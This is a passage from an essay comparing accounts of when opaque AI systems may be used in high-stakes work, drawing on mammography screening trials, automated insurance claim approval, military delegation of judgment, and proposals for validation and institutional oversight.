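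Whether the hospital can explain those 86 recalls without the AI depends on what the radiologists saw. If they saw a suspicious shadow in the outlined area, they can point to it, but if they saw nothing and recalled the woman because her score was very high, they have no explanation apart from the AI. The hospital can explain the diagnosis without the AI, because it comes from a biopsy that any pathologist can examine. Buijsman's condition therefore holds for the diagnosis but perhaps not for every recall. That seems tolerable when a mistaken recall means worry and more tests, but less so if the next step were surgery.

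The discussions may also have wasted some of the software's ability to detect cancer. Radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the software alone. Yet they found cancer in 22% of the women recalled after a flag from the software alone, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist. Part of this gap exists because radiologists were more selective about the software's flags. But even among all flagged women, recalled or not, they found cancer in 1.0% of those flagged by the software alone and 0.5% of those flagged by one radiologist. Some of the 1,800 women who were not recalled may also have had cancer.

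This looks like under-reliance, even though the first readings were independent. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers on another possible explanation. The software may flag cancers whose signs are less obvious to radiologists, who then decline to recall the women because they see nothing, not because they distrust AI. In that case, requiring reasons that a person can state would mean missing some cancers that only the software can detect.

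The software alone did nearly as well as two radiologists at finding cancer, with about half as many recalls. Someone who cared only about these outcomes might well prefer it. But Dembrower and colleagues point out that doctors would never see a large share of the mammograms. If a woman with a clear result later developed cancer, nobody could explain why the software had classified her mammogram as normal. With one radiologist and the software, at least one person looks at every image.

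Later studies support using AI in screening, though not always in the independent role that Buijsman favours. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screenings. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, among 105,934 women divided equally between the two groups. The difference, about 82 women compared with 93, could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Using AI also cut the number of initial readings by radiologists by 44%.

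In MASAI, however, the software's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. The strongest evidence for AI in breast screening therefore comes from a trial in which the software could influence the people checking its work. Radiologists could still point to what they saw in the image, so their decisions may have been explainable even though they were not independent of the software.

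Two other studies are closer to the Stockholm design. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also hid the software's results during the first reading and revealed them at the consensus meeting. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch-led study in which one human reader plus AI found more cancers than two human readers.

### Automatic approval of insurance claims

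In the third case, which Buijsman takes from a 2019 paper by Zerilli and colleagues, a health insurer uses AI to screen claims. If a claim scores high enough, the insurer pays it automatically and checks a sample of these payments to keep the system accurate. An employee assesses every other claim without help from AI and is told only that these are complicated cases that need human attention. The insurer pays a sizeable share of the claims the employee assesses.

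Letting an opaque system approve insurance claims but not refuse them is attractive because claimants who succeed have nothing to contest, and those who fail can talk to the person who refused them. The insurer bears most of the cost of a wrong payment, and it can justify automatic approval by the system's measured reliability.

But the software still has some influence on the employee's review, because she knows that it did not approve the claims on her desk. If she takes this as a sign of fraud, she may judge an honest claim more harshly. Describing the claims to her as complicated helps, and the insurer could help more by mixing in some that the software would have paid.

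The software can also treat people unfairly without refusing anyone. Suppose two groups of customers each submit 1,000 valid claims. The software approves 90% of the first group's claims and 70% of the second group's, and sends the rest to employees, who wrongly refuse 10% of them. The first group then has 10 valid claims refused and the second has 30, because the software sends more of the second group's claims to review. The second group also waits longer for payment. Only a comparison of referral rates would reveal this, so having an employee who can explain each refusal is not a sufficient safeguard.

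Letting an opaque system choose one outcome on its own, while requiring a person to decide the other, works only where the automatic outcome does little harm. Automatic loan approvals could leave people with debts they cannot repay, and when two patients need the last intensive care bed, approving one means refusing the other. The design fits weapons better, where software might be allowed to hold fire on its own but need a person's decision to shoot.

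### Judgment as a limited resource

Soldiers often have no time to gather the independent evidence that Buijsman's cases require. Wood and Rebera start from the military and think that, other things being equal, a commander should not use an opaque system. They think she should prefer to act herself, rely on her subordinates or use a system whose behaviour follows known rules, because an opaque system may fail in ways she cannot predict.

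One argument for relying on people is that good judgment cannot be reduced to rules. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom the law permits it to attack, but miss that he is bathing, which might make a human hesitate. Someone with experience and good character notices such things without a list of what to look for.

People have only so much judgment in a day. Fatigue, stress and too many decisions deplete it, and experienced commanders use less of it on a given problem than novices do. Wood and Rebera conclude that a commander should consider using an opaque system when she would otherwise run out of the judgment she needs for current and upcoming tasks.

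In one hypothetical case, a commander is watching an adversary mobilise air and ground forces. She can cope for now, but not if the enemy opens another front or begins sabotage behind her lines. Her subordinates and superiors are just as busy, and her transparent systems cannot take on enough of the work. If the attack widens and she keeps making every decision herself, small lapses may go unnoticed and add up to a serious mistake. She could instead let an opaque system sort surveillance data, or launch interceptors when certain conditions are met. She could even let it handle the whole process of selecting and engaging targets, but only for incoming missiles and drones.

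A commander should limit her use of an opaque system according to how well she understands it. If she has some idea of its likely mistakes, she can restrict it to a particular area and period; otherwise, she should not use it. Superiors should withhold the system from commanders who lack the honesty or self-knowledge to make this decision.

Nobody can check how much judgment the commander has left. Wood and Rebera compare it to a meter that runs from 100 to 0, but neither she nor her superior can read it. She has to assess herself using the same judgment that fatigue has weakened. After a mistaken attack, she could say she had been close to her limit, and an investigator would have little way of telling whether this was true.

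Their rule for avoiding unnecessary delegation makes this worse. They hold that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day with her judgment almost used up, since otherwise she delegated too much. But she cannot know in advance how much judgment the day will require. If she plans to have none left at the end of an average day, she will run out early on about half of all days. The rule also conflicts with their own advice to keep enough judgment for upcoming tasks. A commander who expects trouble tomorrow should end today with some left.

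Units could reduce the problem by agreeing on warning signs beforehand, such as the number of incoming objects per operator, hours without sleep or slow responses in exercises. These signs would be imperfect because people tire at different rates, which is partly why Wood and Rebera resist a general rule. But they accept that institutional rules can serve as a check on a commander's intuitions, and they present judgment as one of several layers of safety.

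A default against using opaque systems is harder to apply in a hospital. If the Duke physician used the sepsis alert only when she felt overloaded, it would be off on quiet nights, when she might still miss a case. The alert is mainly useful for drawing her attention to patients she is not worried about. Presuming against use makes more sense for a weapon, which can kill someone by mistake, than for a prompt to examine a patient.

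### Knowing a system the way a handler knows a dog

In a 2024 paper, Wood argued against putting too much faith in explainable AI in the military. Wood and Rebera draw on that paper to compare the operator of an AI system to a skilled animal handler, who can tell from subtle cues what the animal is doing and is likely to do next. An operator can similarly get to know an AI system through training and learn to recognise when it is near the limit of its abilities. Explanations may help the operator do this, but they cannot replace the familiarity gained through training.

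This argument has some merit. A dog handler does not need to understand the dog's brain, and an operator who has watched a system fail in exercises may learn more about it than one who has read a list of the features that influenced its output. The argument also fits the evidence that explanations often make people follow a system's advice more without catching more of its errors.

However, a dog handler usually finds out quickly whether the dog was right, while an operator may never learn whether a distant target was really a threat. Dogs also do not change overnight, but an update can alter how a system behaves while its screen looks the same. An operator who is familiar with the system but gets no feedback could be confident and wrong, so she needs exercises with known answers, repeated after each update. Even then, she may recognise only the failures that the exercises included.

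### Validation and institutional oversight

Other proposals depend less on the person using the system. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, want regulators to concentrate on validation, meaning evidence that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They sort systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable:

| | Explainable | Opaque |
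|---|---|---|
| Valid | Reliable and understandable, but often limited to simpler models or lower stakes | Usable in high-stakes work, with safeguards |
| Not valid | Suitable for experiments under supervision | The most dangerous kind, which may call for a ban |

The safeguards include tests before and after deployment, independent auditors, human oversight as a fallback in sensitive uses, and liability for developers. Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if nobody could show carelessness. That suits opaque systems because an injured person would not have to find the fault inside the model. She would still have to show that the system caused her injury. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also want developers to provide explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

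The classification rightly ranks a reliable opaque model above an unreliable interpretable one, at least for high-stakes work. But a model's validity depends on where and how it is used. A system that is valid at one hospital may not be valid at another, and one that is valid for prompting an examination may not be valid for ordering antibiotics. Testing the software alone also doesn't show how many of its alarms clinicians will dismiss. Regulators would have to validate the software, its intended use and clinicians' responses together, in the place where people will use it.

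*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) gives the main role to institutions. It proposes first removing avoidable opacity, such as poor documentation. Developers and experts would then use explanation tools to monitor the opacity that remains, and set limits on where the system may operate. Finally, people would rely on institutions they have reason to trust, through outside audits, human oversight and a way to challenge decisions. Complaints and failures would send the system back to an earlier stage.

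In one illustration, a hospital uses an opaque model to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. The hospital does not let the model operate alone, and it documents each diagnosis. Patients receive a plain explanation and can consult a human expert. In another, a welfare agency rejects applicants without saying why. An audit finds unclear language, missing documents and no appeal process, so the agency starts giving specific reasons, citing the rules and letting people appeal.

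The welfare example supports Herrera and Calderón's first step better than their last, because the agency solved the problem by removing opacity it had never needed. The X-ray example is more relevant, but an institution could adopt all the safeguards it describes, and be open, courteous and easy to appeal to, yet still be wrong about whether its model works. Herrera and Calderón compare trust in AI to trust in vaccines, which people accept without knowing the biochemistry. But people have reason to trust health authorities about vaccines partly because the vaccines have been tested in trials.

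Validation is also insufficient on its own, because a sepsis alert can pass an excellent trial and still become unreliable later. Someone then has to notice, have the authority to switch it off and answer to the patients it harmed. The two proposals share several safeguards, including audits and human oversight, but a hospital would need both the testing emphasised in one and the powers and procedures emphasised in the other. Neither covers in much detail how a physician should use an output she disagrees with.

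### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In spite of their different starting points, the four accounts broadly support these conditions for using an opaque system where mistakes are serious:

- people know how well it performs at the task in question, and what kinds of mistakes it makes;
- they have looked for a more transparent system, or a safer role for the opaque one;
- it operates within set limits, and someone can withdraw it;
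- particular people or organisations answer for the results.

Most of them would add that the people affected must be able to challenge a decision. Wood and Rebera say little about this, and an appeal would come too late for the target of an attack.

Wood and Rebera start from a presumption against opaque systems, and their stricter statements allow delegation only when people would otherwise be unable to exercise judgment. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would allow a well-tested system in ordinary conditions too. Under their view, a hospital could use a sepsis alert that demonstrably saves lives every day, while Wood and Rebera's stricter statements could limit it to times when the ward is overwhelmed.

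The three accounts also give the human different roles. Buijsman would have people reach the decision on separate evidence rather than merely check the system's output. Herrera and Calderón include professionals who can override that output, a role in which people have often performed badly. Wood and Rebera's commander may do her most important work beforehand, by choosing the system's limits, and then leave it to intercept missiles too quickly for her to review each one.

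Another conflict is whether others must be able to check the grounds for using a system. Auditors can repeat a test or read a record of complaints, but they cannot check a commander's sense that she is nearing her limit, and Wood and Rebera think no rule could fully replace that sense.

The accounts are hardest to reconcile when only the model detects the danger. Suppose a trial shows that giving antibiotics to every patient flagged for sepsis saves lives, although physicians can find nothing wrong with many of them. If validation is enough to justify using the model, these patients should be treated. Herrera and Calderón could accept treatment with limits, audits and a way to complain. Buijsman would have no objection based on outcomes, but the physician could not explain the decision without the model. She could tell the patient that one in five people with this score has sepsis and that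 treating all of them early saves lives. That is a reason for treatment, but it depends on a score whose basis neither she nor the patient can examine.
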